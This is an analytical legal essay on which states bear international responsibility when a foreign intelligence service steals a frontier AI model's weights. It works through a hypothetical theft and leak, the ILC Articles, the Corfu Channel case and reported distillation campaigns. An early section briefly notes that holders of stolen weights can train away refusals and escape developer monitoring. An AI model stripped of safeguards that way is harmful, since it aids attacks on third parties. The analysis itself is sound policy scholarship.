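# State responsibility when a foreign intelligence service steals AI model weights from a domestic firm

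## What is the legal question when a state's spies steal AI weights from a foreign firm?

State responsibility is the international law on when a state has broken its obligations to other states and what it then owes them. Most of its rules grew out of disputes over mistreated foreigners, mined straits and polluted rivers. The theft of an AI model from a private company by a foreign intelligence service is a new and awkward case, because the company's own state is a victim but may also have been best placed to prevent the theft. Use of the stolen copy may then harm a third country. The disputed question is whether that country can hold the company's state responsible as well as the state that stole the model.

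### What the thief takes

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training until the model performs well. RAND, an American research institute, described them in a 2024 report as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. Helen Toner leads a Georgetown University centre on security and technology and once sat on the board of OpenAI. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said the file containing the weights is probably several terabytes for today's leading models, which makes stealing it difficult but possible. A thief who gets the file, she told the senators, gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. The thief can also modify the model or build on it. Running such a model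 still requires servers with specialised chips, though far fewer than training it did.

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so the firm may not notice the theft. If it does, it cannot recover the weights as an owner might recover a stolen painting, because the thief can hand over one drive and keep another, and no inspection can prove that nobody kept a duplicate. The firm also cannot disable a file on someone else's machines the way it can disable a stolen password by changing it.

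Other countries have reason to worry because a stolen copy runs outside its developer's monitoring. The leading American companies run their models on servers they control, let customers in over the network, and watch for misuse, with what Toner calls mixed success. A stolen model may still refuse dangerous requests, since its makers trained it to, but whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. Hostile actors could use stolen models without oversight and bypass their safety mechanisms, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), an Israeli news report on security at the labs. AI companies' own risk documents, which Toner cites, list help with sophisticated cyberattacks and with bioterrorism by amateurs among the severe risks that their systems might soon pose, and both could harm people outside the country where the theft happened.

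### One case and three claims

A hypothetical case shows how each state is involved. A private firm in State A trains a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models. State B's intelligence service breaks into the firm's network and copies the weights. It gives a copy to a contractor to adapt, and that copy leaks from the contractor's systems. A group with no ties to State B obtains the leaked copy and uses the model to attack hospitals in State C, causing ward closures, lost records and patient deaths.

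State A is the host state, State B the thief state and State C the harmed state. We leave open for now how well the firm guarded the file and what State A had required of it, because much of the answer depends on those two facts.

If State B's intelligence service steals model weights from a firm in State A, State A can complain to State B. The hard legal question is which rule State B broke, because lawyers disagree about whether espionage as such is unlawful. Attributing the theft to State B will not be very difficult once the evidence shows that its intelligence service did it, since an intelligence service is an organ of its state.

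State C lost nothing in the theft, but it also has a grievance against State B. Its complaint is that State B took dangerous weights and let them leak. State B's service did not attack the hospitals and presumably did not want anyone else to. State C also cannot simply rely on State A's complaint, because even if State B owed State A a duty to stay out of State A's computer networks, it did not necessarily owe State C the same duty.

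State C's claim against State A is the difficult one, because State A did not steal or leak the weights or attack anyone. State C would have to argue that State A should have made the firm's weights harder to steal. Even so, it might well prefer this claim to one against State B. State B will probably deny everything, and the proof may be in the files of intelligence agencies that will not release it. International courts can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented, and State A may have consented when State B has not.

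All of these claims are made by one government against another. A lawsuit by the firm against a careless supplier, or the prosecution of a bribed employee, falls under national law, which has different rules.

### Breach, duty and effort

The standard statement of the rules comes from the International Law Commission (2007), a United Nations body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law. It adopted 59 articles on state responsibility in 2001, with a commentary on each, and later printed them in its yearbook. Courts and governments treat much of the ILC Articles, as lawyers call them, as customary law, even though they are not a treaty. Customary law binds states because they have long followed it as law.

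Under article 2, an internationally wrongful act is an act or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of that state's international obligations. Damage is required only if the particular obligation requires it.

In State C's claim against State A, attribution is easier to establish than breach. If State A's parliament passed no security rules for AI firms, or its agencies failed to act on a warning, those are failures of State A's own organs. State C therefore does not need to show that the firm or the spies acted for State A, but it does need to show that the failures breached an obligation owed to State C.

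The ILC Articles do not supply the duty that State A must have breached. They contain secondary rules, which determine when a breach has occurred and what follows from it. The duties come from primary rules, found in treaties and custom. For example, a treaty obligation to protect foreign embassies is a primary rule, and the requirement to make full reparation for the injury caused by breaching it is a secondary rule. People who reason back from the dead patients in State C to somebody's liability tend to skip the primary rule, but the claim against State A cannot proceed without one.

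Secondary rules matter a good deal once a breach exists. Article 35 puts restitution first among the forms of reparation. The responsible state must restore the situation that existed before the wrong, unless that is materially impossible or wholly out of proportion. With stolen weights, restitution will usually be impossible, because State B can delete its own copy but not the one that leaked. The parties will therefore soon be arguing about compensation and who should pay it.

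Due diligence is one of the primary rules. It requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm. A state breaches it by failing to take those steps, and the harm alone does not prove a breach. In its commentary on article 2, the Commission declined to set a general rule on fault, negligence or lack of due diligence, and left the standard to depend on each obligation. In its separate articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities, published in the same yearbook volume, the Commission explained that a state does not have to guarantee that no harm will occur, but must take more care as the risk grows.

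State A would have met a duty of this kind if it had required strong security, inspected the firm and passed on what it knew about foreign intruders, even if State B still got in. If State A's agencies had watched State B probing the network for a year and told nobody, State C would have some basis for arguing that State A had breached the duty.

Under Article 14, a state that must prevent a particular event breaches that duty only when the event occurs. It therefore matters whether State A's supposed duty is to prevent the theft or the later harm abroad, which may come months afterwards and depend on several other people's decisions. Lawyers also have to find a source for the duty. For example, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) derives a duty to regulate AI's extinction risk from the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which states should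 act against grave dangers before the science is certain.

Discussions of due diligence usually concern private wrongdoers because private conduct is not normally attributed to a state. If a mob, a polluter or a gang of hackers injures a foreign country from a state's territory, the injured country can hold that state responsible only for its own failure to stop them. The International Court of Justice reasoned this way in 1980 about the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran. It did not at first treat the militants' attack as Iran's act, but it held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy. When the wrongdoer is itself a state, the injured country already has a government to pursue and less reason to look for a second. The hospital case involves both kinds of wrongdoer, a foreign service at the break-in and a private group at the end.

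### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Much of the news about stolen AI is about distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, rather than the theft of weights. Distillation is an ordinary technique. Google, as Toner notes, uses it to make its smaller Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and academics use it routinely.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, issued a public advisory with the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the companies used millions of requests to draw billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the campaigns had begun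 by late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. They accepted distillation as a legitimate technique but objected to the misuse of accounts and the evasion of controls. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that they also listed the American models each company had targeted and how it had disguised its requests.

How much the companies gained from distillation is debatable. The agencies wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. Toner had told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and that public information did not show how large its role was. She was definite that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, which is the point that matters for the law. It lets a developer speed up or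 skip some stages of building its own model.

Distillation and theft differ legally because of how each is done. A distiller uses the model as a customer. Anthropic counted more than 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges in the campaigns it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and the American companies treated such use as a breach of their terms of service, which is a matter of contract. In the hospital case, an intelligence service breaks in and takes the file. The distillers are also companies, and a state is not responsible for their conduct merely because its government knows about it. Article 8 of the ILC Articles requires that they act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

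A host state would also have to respond differently to weight theft and distillation. To protect weights, it can demand locked-down networks and staff vetting. To stop distillation, it would have to make firms police their paying customers, and Toner warned that tighter filters would also block legitimate work. If a distilled model later harms a third country, its link to the American model is less direct, because the damage also depends on its own developer's data, training and design choices. Distillation can still harm the companies, but an accusation of distillation, even on an industrial scale, is no evidence that anyone has taken weights. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), from April, and Kelley's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), from September, both report on distillation, though their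 headlines blur the distinction by referring to stealing secrets.

### What is publicly known

No confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights has been found in the public record up to early December 2026. This is weaker evidence that no such theft has happened than it may seem, because copying a file leaves the original in place, intelligence services do not announce their successes, and a robbed company has reasons to keep quiet.

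Thieves have certainly taken things other than weights from AI companies. Toner's list, which runs to April 2026, starts with an intruder who got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of taking confidential files, many of them about the company's AI chips. It was the first AI-related conviction under the US Economic Espionage Act. In April hackers stole four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading labs. The data was not model weights, though it was about as large as a frontier model's weights.

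On 30 September OpenAI found a recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a conference-room television. Prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, and the criminal complaint included no explanation of what he meant to do with the recordings. This evidence is not enough to count the incident as a state operation.

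The companies expect such operations. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs monitoring its own staff, according to Constantin's (2026) summary of Financial Times reporting, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they join.

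On 4 December the Financial Times reported on security reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI. The reviews placed both companies at or just below level three on RAND's five-level scale, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that a lab at level three can keep out criminal groups without state backing but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. Both accounts are second-hand, and the Financial Times relied on two unnamed people for the rating. If these accounts are right, State B would not need much luck to break in, and a host government would struggle to convince a court that it had not foreseen such a theft.

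## Who is responsible for the theft itself?

Foreseeing the theft does not make it the host state's act. The ILC Articles attribute an act to a state only if the person who acted has a recognised link to that state, such as working for one of its organs or following its instructions. Neither the place of the act nor the state's ability to prevent it is such a link. In the hospital case, the theft is State B's act, and the arguments for treating it as State A's are weak. It is much less certain that State B broke any rule by stealing the weights.

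### State B's spies and the people they use

Under article 4, anything a state organ does in its official capacity is an act of that state, whatever the organ's rank and whether it makes laws, judges cases or spies. State B can't avoid responsibility by leaving its intelligence service off its official list of agencies. *First report on State responsibility* (Crawford, 1998) explains that a state remains responsible for a body that really acts as its organ, even if national law denies the body that status. James Crawford wrote the report as the Commission's Special Rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts on a topic, and he saw the ILC Articles through to their adoption.

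*Scenario 09*, a hypothetical case published by the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), is a close parallel. Hackers take hundreds of terabytes of technical data, emails and memos from a country's hi-tech companies. After more than a year of investigation, the victim state traces the operation to a foreign military unit, which had help from a diplomat and from an insider at one of the companies. Attributing the acts of the unit and the diplomat to their state is legally straightforward because both are state organs, so the difficult part of such a case is the investigation.

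Under Article 7, a state organ that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions still acts for its state, provided that it acts in its official capacity. State B therefore could not defend itself merely by showing that it had ordered its service to leave foreign AI firms alone. Without this rule, a government could avoid responsibility by forbidding on paper what its officers do in practice. The International Law Commission's *Summary record of the 2553rd meeting* (1998) reports that Crawford recalled the Caire case of 1929, in which a claims commission held Mexico responsible for officers who had acted "under cover of their official character".

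Purely private conduct falls outside article 7, but the line between private and official conduct is blurry. An officer might use the service's tools to copy the weights and then sell a second copy for his own profit. The sale looks private, unlike the copying, which looks official, but he could not have made the sale without his post. Willem Riphagen, an earlier Special Rapporteur, thought the distinction somewhat artificial in his *Seventh Report on State Responsibility* (1986), because an officer's motives are often unclear even to himself and make no difference to the victim. He proposed dropping the requirement that the organ act in its official capacity, but the Commission kept it.

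Intelligence services also use people who are not on the payroll. Under Article 8, these people's conduct is the state's if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control. Crawford had written "direction and control", but the drafting committee changed "and" to "or". If State B hires hackers and tells them to fetch a particular file, those instructions are enough to make the theft State B's conduct. The same is true if State B bribes an employee and tells them what to copy.

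Control is harder to establish because international courts disagree about how much article 8 requires. The International Court of Justice requires effective control, which CCDCOE takes to mean that the state can control how an operation begins and proceeds and when it ends. Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have adopted that test for cyber operations. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted overall control, which a state has if it finances, trains or equips an organised group and helps plan its operations. If State B pays and trains a hacking group and helps it plan, but the group chooses the AI firm and runs the break-in itself, the theft might be State B's act under the tribunal's test but probably not under the Court's. A state that only buys weights from criminals who have already stolen them is in a different position, because the thieves were working for themselves.

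State C cares more about what happened after the break-in. Nobody instructed State B's contractor to let the model leak, so article 8 is an awkward basis for attributing the leak to State B. State C would have a stronger argument if it challenged the service's decision to give a dangerous file to a contractor with poor security, because the service is a state organ and its conduct is attributable to State B under article 4. The attack on the hospitals is not attributable to State B under any of these tests, because the attackers had no ties to it.

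### Draft article 12 on foreign organs

State A could once have cited draft article 12, which the Commission provisionally adopted in 1975 to cover the conduct of other states' organs. If an organ of one state acted officially in another state's territory, or in other territory under that state's jurisdiction, its conduct did not count as an act of the state where it happened. The territorial state was still responsible for any related conduct attributable to it under the ordinary rules. In the hospital case, the break-in would not be attributed to State A, but its police's inaction would be if they had ignored a warning about the break-in.

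In comments that the Commission published in 1981, West Germany called the article's content "something that can be taken for granted" and said the draft could do without it. Riphagen defended the article in 1986. He reasoned that in peacetime an organ of one state can act officially in another's territory only with that state's consent. He thought it useful to establish that consent does not by itself make the territorial state responsible for what the foreign organ then does.

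That reasoning suits a foreign customs post or an allied airbase, but not espionage. State A never consented to the break-in, and State B's officers may have acted remotely. Although the rule was justified by consent, State A has an even stronger claim to it than a state that invited foreign officers in, because State A tried to keep them out. Crawford later dropped Riphagen's assumption and wrote that when one state acts on another's territory for its own purposes, "with or without the consent of the territorial State", the territorial state is not responsible unless there is some other basis for attribution.

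It is also debatable whether a remote hacker acts at a keyboard in State B, on the firm's servers in State A, or in both places, but the answer does not affect whether the theft is attributable to State A. If the conduct took place in State B, it has no territorial connection to State A. If it took place in State A, draft article 12 excluded attributing it to State A solely because it occurred there.

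A foreign organ's conduct can become the host state's in one way. Under article 6 of the final text, a state answers for an organ that another state has placed at its disposal, if the organ is exercising the borrowing state's governmental authority. Crawford told the Commission that this was a narrow concept, according to a United Nations report on its 1998 session. He said the organ has to serve the borrowing state's purposes and be under its control, at least on policy. If State A borrowed a team of hackers from an ally to test its AI firms' defences under its own authority, their intrusions could be State A's acts. Article 6 does not cover a hostile service, because it is plainly not at State A's disposal.

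The Commission dropped draft article 12 because it was redundant. Crawford objected to four draft articles that only listed conduct not attributable to a state, which he considered empty because the draft already required a positive ground for attribution in every case. Members generally agreed to delete them and keep anything useful for the commentary. By August 1998, the text in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility. Draft articles provisionally adopted by the Drafting Committee* (1998) marked articles 11 to 14 for deletion.

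Crawford told the International Law Commission that the conduct of one state in another's territory "required further reflection", possibly in the chapter on a state's responsibility in connection with another state's act. As adopted in 2001, that chapter covers states that aid or assist another state's wrongful act, direct and control it, or coerce another state into committing it. None of these categories fits a state whose firm was robbed. State C therefore cannot present the deletion of draft article 12 as a decision to make territorial states responsible for foreign spies. State C also lost nothing when the article's second paragraph was deleted, because article 4 still covers failures by State A's own police and regulators.

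### The firm's own lapse

Suppose the firm left a server unpatched or gave too many engineers access to the weights. Its carelessness is not State A's act either, for the same reason that the militants' attack in Tehran was not at first Iran's act. A speaker in a debate recorded by the International Law Commission (1975) contrasted private conduct with that of a policeman, whose wrongful entry into a foreign embassy is the act of the state. State C can complain that State A's regulators never inspected the firm, but it cannot treat the unpatched server as State A's omission.

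A ministry's research laboratory acts for the state under article 4, as does an agency that keeps a copy of a private firm's model for testing. A company does not act for the state merely because the state owns it. Crawford wrote that the state must actually use the control that comes with ownership to produce the conduct in question. He worried that a looser rule would make everything a state-owned corporation does an act of the state.

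Article 5 applies to private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and only while they are exercising it. Crawford's examples were airlines that carry out immigration control and companies that run prisons. An AI firm that guards its own files is not exercising governmental authority, however much the country depends on those files. If State A's law let the firm grant official security clearances, and the firm cleared one of State B's agents, that lapse could be attributed to State A. Some cases in between would be hard to decide, such as a firm that operates classified systems for the defence ministry. Crawford preferred to explain governmental authority through examples rather than have the Commission define it.

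The firm's conduct also falls within article 8 if State A directs it. If an agency ordered the firm to connect its model to a government network, and the thieves came in through that connection, the exposure would result from State A's own instructions. Ordinary regulation is not enough, because the direction has to concern the particular conduct. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) reports that a US executive order of June 2026 told federal agencies to prioritise the cyber defence of AI systems. Such an order does not make a laboratory's mistakes attributable to the government.

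Ian Brownlie, a British member of the Commission, suggested in 1998 that lawyers could avoid some of these puzzles by changing the obligation. Speaking of privatised prisons, he said that a state should have to guarantee the result. It would then not matter whether the prison company was a state organ. If State A had promised other states that no frontier model's weights would leave its firms without permission, the careless engineer's status would not matter either, but State C has no promise that strong to rely on.

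### Proposals to make due diligence a rule of attribution

A minority of lawyers would treat due diligence as more than a primary rule. Chircop (2018), in *A Due Diligence Standard of Attribution in Cyberspace*, argues that a cyber operation should be attributable to a state that fails to exercise due diligence over it. His reason is that victims can rarely prove who controlled an attack, because hackers hide their identities and governments work through groups they can disown. He criticises the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential study of cyber operations by a group of legal experts, for keeping to the usual ILC rules on attribution.

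In *Due diligence as a secondary rule of general international law*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2021) explains that the Commission made several of the secondary rules in the ILC Articles by generalising from primary ones. It also discussed due diligence as a possible secondary rule, but never wrote an article on it. Mackenzie-Gray Scott proposes using the same method to formulate that rule, which he thinks could develop the law on state responsibility for the conduct of non-state actors. He finds some support in older practice, quoting a British Foreign Office instruction passed to the American ambassador in Mexico in 1913. Under that instruction, a government was not liable for damage done by insurgents it could not control unless it had been negligent and might have prevented the damage.

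The 1913 instruction can equally support the ordinary view, since a negligent government may be liable for its own negligence without being responsible for the insurgents' acts. In the Commission's 1998 debate on insurgents, one view was that speaking of a state's responsibility for their acts was a conceptual error when the real complaint was its failure to take preventive measures. *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) applies similar reasoning to cyberspace. If a state fails to act against hackers, the conduct to attribute is that failure, which is easy to attribute because the state's own officials failed to act. The victim does not need to prove who the hackers were working for. The paper found that several governments' position papers were muddled about this, and that some treated due diligence as an alternative to the ILC Articles when responsibility would otherwise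 be impossible to establish.

This removes much, but not all, of the reason for Chircop's proposal. His rule would let the victim treat a careless state as if it had carried out the whole attack, and so claim more and retaliate harder than it could over an omission. That is also the main objection to the proposal, because a government that was slow to close down a criminal server would be in the same legal position as one that had ordered the attack. Chircop acknowledges that his standard conflicts with the principle that only the conduct of a state's organs or agents is attributable to it. He considers whether it could stand as a special rule, which would displace the general one under article 55 of the ILC Articles. That would first require evidence that states have accepted such a rule.

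Mackenzie-Gray Scott's proposal is harder to dismiss on principle, because the distinction between primary and secondary rules is not clear-cut. Schmid and Erceiş, who treat due diligence as a primary rule, mention Samantha Besson's finding that every twentieth-century attempt to classify it wholly as one or the other failed. However, Mackenzie-Gray Scott is describing where legal practice should go, and does not say that the law already contains his rule.

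Neither proposal helps State C's claim against State A much. Both scholars address non-state actors, whose conduct might otherwise not be attributable to any state, whereas the theft is already attributable to State B. Chircop's standard would also have the strange result of attributing the espionage operation to State A, its target, because State A guarded the firm badly.

### Whether State B broke any rule

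Finding an obligation that the theft breached is harder than attributing the theft to a state, because international law does not generally ban peacetime spying. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that no customary rule prohibits economic cyber espionage, and the *Tallinn Manual* draws no legal distinction between it and other cyber espionage. States also do not agree that the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property protects trade secrets against foreign spies.

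State A's most promising argument is that the intrusion violated its sovereignty. Governments disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a rule or only a principle underlying more specific rules, such as the bans on force and on intervention. If it is a rule, a state can break it by interfering in another's territory, including the computer systems there. If it is only a principle, the interference is unlawful only when it breaks one of the more specific rules. Britain has taken the second view of cyber operations since 2018. The United States has avoided choosing. Its 2021 statement accepts that a cyber operation may violate international law in certain circumstances, but does not commit to sovereignty as an independent rule.

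Those who regard sovereignty as a rule also disagree about what breaks it. France and the 55-member African Union hold that any unauthorised access by a foreign state is enough. In 2024 Austria applied a similar view to industrial cyber espionage. Most Western governments that accept the rule take a position closer to the *Tallinn Manual*, whose test is physical damage, loss of function or interference with inherently governmental functions. Copying model weights normally causes none of these.

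Under the *Tallinn Manual* approach, the thief's location also matters a great deal. In CCDCOE's scenario, the military unit that hacks the companies from its own country does not violate the victim state's sovereignty. The diplomat and the insider might, because they spy from inside the victim state, although the insider's conduct counts only if it is attributable to the foreign state. Using the embassy for the operation also breaches the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations. State B may therefore act lawfully if it takes the weights over the internet, but unlawfully if it takes the same file and does the same damage by sending an officer to work at the firm under a false name.

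Kurosaki, a Japanese professor of international law, argues that customary law is moving towards the French and African view and that AI will speed this up, because governments that used to want freedom to hack abroad now own or host model weights they badly want to protect. He cites American export controls on advanced model weights, since rescinded, as official recognition that the spread of weights matters to national security. He answers the objection that states hack each other constantly by citing the Nicaragua case of 1986. The International Court of Justice reasoned there that a breach does not weaken a customary rule if the offender denies or excuses the conduct, but would if the offender claimed the conduct was lawful.

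This is a reasonable prediction, but it does not yet give State A a reliable claim. Custom depends on the practice and legal beliefs of the states most affected, and the United States and Britain, which have capable intelligence services, have not accepted the rule. Officials also do not always deny or excuse espionage. In 2015, after an intrusion into the US Office of Personnel Management exposed the records of more than 21 million people, a former director of the CIA and NSA called it "honorable espionage work". Kurosaki replies that stolen weights are worse than stolen records because the victim loses the capability itself. That overstates the loss, because State A's firm still has its model. State A has lost control over who else can use it. This loss may be very serious, but it is not the kind of damage that the *Tallinn Manual* requires.

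The rule against intervention fits the theft even less well. It forbids one state from coercing another on matters the second is free to decide, such as its economic or foreign policy. Secretly copying a file does not force State A's government to do anything. State A would have a stronger case if State B later threatened to publish the weights unless State A lifted its sanctions, but the unlawful act would then be the threat rather than the theft.

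Governments have also made political promises about commercial espionage. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither of their governments would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property, including trade secrets, to give companies a competitive advantage. The leaders of the G20 endorsed a similar commitment at Antalya that November. These commitments were not treaties, and breaking them does not by itself make a state responsible under international law. They also cover only theft for commercial advantage. State B would have broken such a promise if it took the weights to help its own AI companies compete, but not if it wanted them for its army or intelligence service. A frontier model is useful for all of these purposes, so State B can always claim that it took the weights for military or intelligence use. The norms in a 2015 report on state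 conduct in cyberspace by a group of UN governmental experts did not mention economic cyber espionage.

### State A's position if the theft was lawful

If the theft breached no obligation, State A has no right under the law of state responsibility to demand that State B delete its copy or pay compensation. It also cannot take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation towards State B. Countermeasures would normally be unlawful, but an injured state may use them to make a wrongdoer comply. If State A took countermeasures in the mistaken belief that State B had broken the law, State A could itself be responsible for a wrongful act.

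State A could still expel diplomats, impose lawful sanctions and prosecute the spies under its own criminal law. Kurosaki notes that Washington has used sanctions and indictments against state-linked hackers for a decade, but that these measures penalize them only after the event. State A's allies could take similar steps under their own laws without a shared legal finding against State B. A plea of necessity, which can excuse an otherwise unlawful response to a grave and imminent peril, would be difficult to make while the stolen copy sat unused on State B's servers.

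State A may have helped create this problem. A government that denies sovereignty is a legal rule so that its own spies can enter foreign networks will struggle to invoke that rule when foreign spies enter one of its AI firms. Kurosaki sees this conflict in American and British policy.

Even if the theft was lawful, it remains State B's act, not State A's. But State C's claim against State B would then have to rest on some duty about how to handle dangerous weights, because taking them was not a wrong. Against State A, State C might invoke the duty recognised in the Corfu Channel case of 1949, under which a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to other states' rights. A lawful theft would not be such an act, so State C would have to show that State A's duty extended to the harm that the stolen model did later.

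## Does due diligence cover harm done by another state, or only by private actors?

Discussions of the Corfu Channel duty usually concern private wrongdoers, which leaves open whether it also applies when the wrongdoer is a foreign government. The case itself suggests that it does, since the only suspects either side named were governments.

### The minefield in the Corfu Channel

The best-known statement of the duty is in the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), a dispute between Britain and Albania over two British warships that struck mines. The North Corfu Channel separates the Greek island of Corfu from the mainland and lies partly in Albanian waters. The British navy swept it for mines in October 1944, found none, and checked it again early in 1945. In May 1946 an Albanian shore battery fired at two British cruisers in the channel. Albania then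 insisted that foreign ships needed its permission to pass, but Britain disputed this. On 22 October 1946 Britain sent two cruisers and two destroyers through, partly to see whether Albania would fire again.

The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine off the Albanian port of Saranda. The destroyer Volage took her in tow and struck a second mine. Britain counted 44 dead and 42 injured, while the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, a short summary of the judgment, puts the deaths at 45. Three weeks later British minesweepers cut 22 moored mines of a German type in the same stretch of water. Both governments accepted that the mines had been laid recently.

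Britain formally accused Albania of laying the mines but hardly argued the point, because Albania had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats. Britain mainly argued that Yugoslavia, a close ally of Albania that was not a party to the case, had laid them at Albania's request or with its agreement. Karel Kovacic, a former Yugoslav naval officer, testified that he had seen mines loaded onto two Yugoslav minesweepers in Sibenik. He said the ships sailed on about 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions.

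The Court did not identify who laid the mines. It sent experts to Sibenik and decided that Kovacic's evidence was not enough, because he had not seen anyone lay the mines and the Court had no direct confirmation of what others had told him. A treaty of friendship between Albania and Yugoslavia did not prove that they had committed a crime together. The judges wrote that such a serious accusation "would require a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". They also dismissed as conjecture a suggestion by one of Albania's lawyers that Greece had laid the mines.

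### What Albania knew and failed to do

Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must have known about the mines, whoever laid them. The International Court of Justice held that a state's control over its territory does not prove that it knew, or should have known, about every unlawful act there, and does not shift the burden of proof. But because that control makes it hard for a foreign government to collect evidence, the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

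Some of this evidence concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania had watched the channel closely since May. After the British sweep, it complained to the United Nations about the minesweepers but not about the mines, although laying them without its consent would have seriously violated its sovereignty. It also opened no investigation.

The rest of the evidence was physical. The nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore, and the minelayers would have needed at least two hours in the area. On a moonless night in January 1949, the Court's experts used a low motor ship with its lights out to test whether a look-out post could have missed the minelayers. Observers on the coast could see and hear the ship. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without the Albanian government's knowledge.

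Once Albania knew about the mines, it had to notify shipping and warn the approaching warships. The Court based this duty on humanity, on the freedom of maritime communication, and on every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". A look-out post had reported the British ships at about one o'clock, nearly two hours before the first explosion. Even if the minelayers had finished only the night before, Albania had time to warn the ships, but it did nothing. The Court held Albania responsible for the explosions and the deaths by eleven votes to five.

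Albania's breach was failing to warn of the mines. The Court did not hold that Albania should have kept the minelayers out. The duty to warn was largely undisputed, since Albania's lawyer had accepted that Albania would be responsible if it had known of the mines in time to give a warning. The judgment is therefore strong authority for a duty to warn of a known danger, but weaker authority for a duty to guard against an unknown one.

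In December 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay £843,947 for the loss of the Saumarez, the damage to the Volage, and the deaths and injuries. Britain had asked for £875,000. Albania owed the full award even though someone else had laid the mines, which matters for the rule on concurrent causes.

### The dissenting judges

The dissenters mostly disputed what Albania knew and how closely it had to watch its coast. Krylov (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov (translation)*, argued that a coastal state has no duty to prevent secret minelaying, because even a well-organised coastguard can miss it. He thought a state was responsible only if it was at fault, and he saw no culpable negligence in how Albania, a small country with few resources, watched its coast.

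Judge Badawi Pasha's dissent (1949) rejected any general duty of coastal vigilance. Even if there were one, he wrote, Britain would have to show that Albania's breach caused the explosions. He also objected that the Court had found much of the same evidence too weak to prove collusion but strong enough to prove knowledge. Judge Winiarski's dissent (1949) did not accept the Court's legal basis for Albania's responsibility.

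The dissents of Ecer and Azevedo are the most useful on the question of who the wrongdoer is. Albania had chosen Bohuslav Ecer as a temporary judge because the Court had no Albanian member. In *Dissenting Opinion by Dr. Ecer* (1949), he generally agreed with the majority on the law but thought Britain had not proved Albania's knowledge. He suspected that the culprit was "perhaps a State, or perhaps a group of militarist adventurers" with their own ships. He did not suggest that Albania's duty depended on which it was.

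Judge Azevedo was not sure that Albania had known about the mines, but he considered it negligent because it had not posted look-outs in the most suitable places (*Dissenting Opinion by Judge Azevedo*, 1949). He wrote that a state that learns of harm by another state and does nothing to prevent it is just as responsible, and that if it cannot prevent the consequences, it must still make the danger known. His dissent went further than the majority, which did not adopt his standard of negligence.

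According to Judge Azevedo, someone argued in the Corfu Channel case that the duty to give notice fell on the minelayer and not on a third party who found out. State A might make a similar argument about State B's theft. The minelaying argument failed in 1949, and Albania's own lawyer accepted that a third party who found out did have the duty.

### Whether the minelayer's identity mattered

The Court held Albania responsible without ruling out that Yugoslavia had laid the mines. If the duty covered only harm by private actors, the Court would have had to rule out Yugoslavia first. The Court never applied the duty to harm by a foreign state, because it never found that a foreign state had laid the mines, but its decision does not support a rule limited to private wrongdoers.

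The wording of the duty also fits governments at least as well as private groups. It refers to acts contrary to the rights of other states, and in general only states can violate international law. CCDCOE's *Due diligence* makes this point to explain why private hacking needs separate treatment. A criminal gang that shuts down a foreign hospital may not breach international law, so lawyers have to explain why its conduct triggers the duty. The commentary to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* does this by including private cyber operations that have serious adverse consequences for another state.

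Rule 6 of the Manual requires a state to exercise due diligence in not allowing its territory, or cyber infrastructure under its governmental control, to be used for cyber operations that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. Rule 7 requires the state to take all feasible measures to end such operations. Neither rule exempts operations by a foreign government. The Manual is not a treaty and is not binding, but its experts agreed unanimously that due diligence is a binding general duty.

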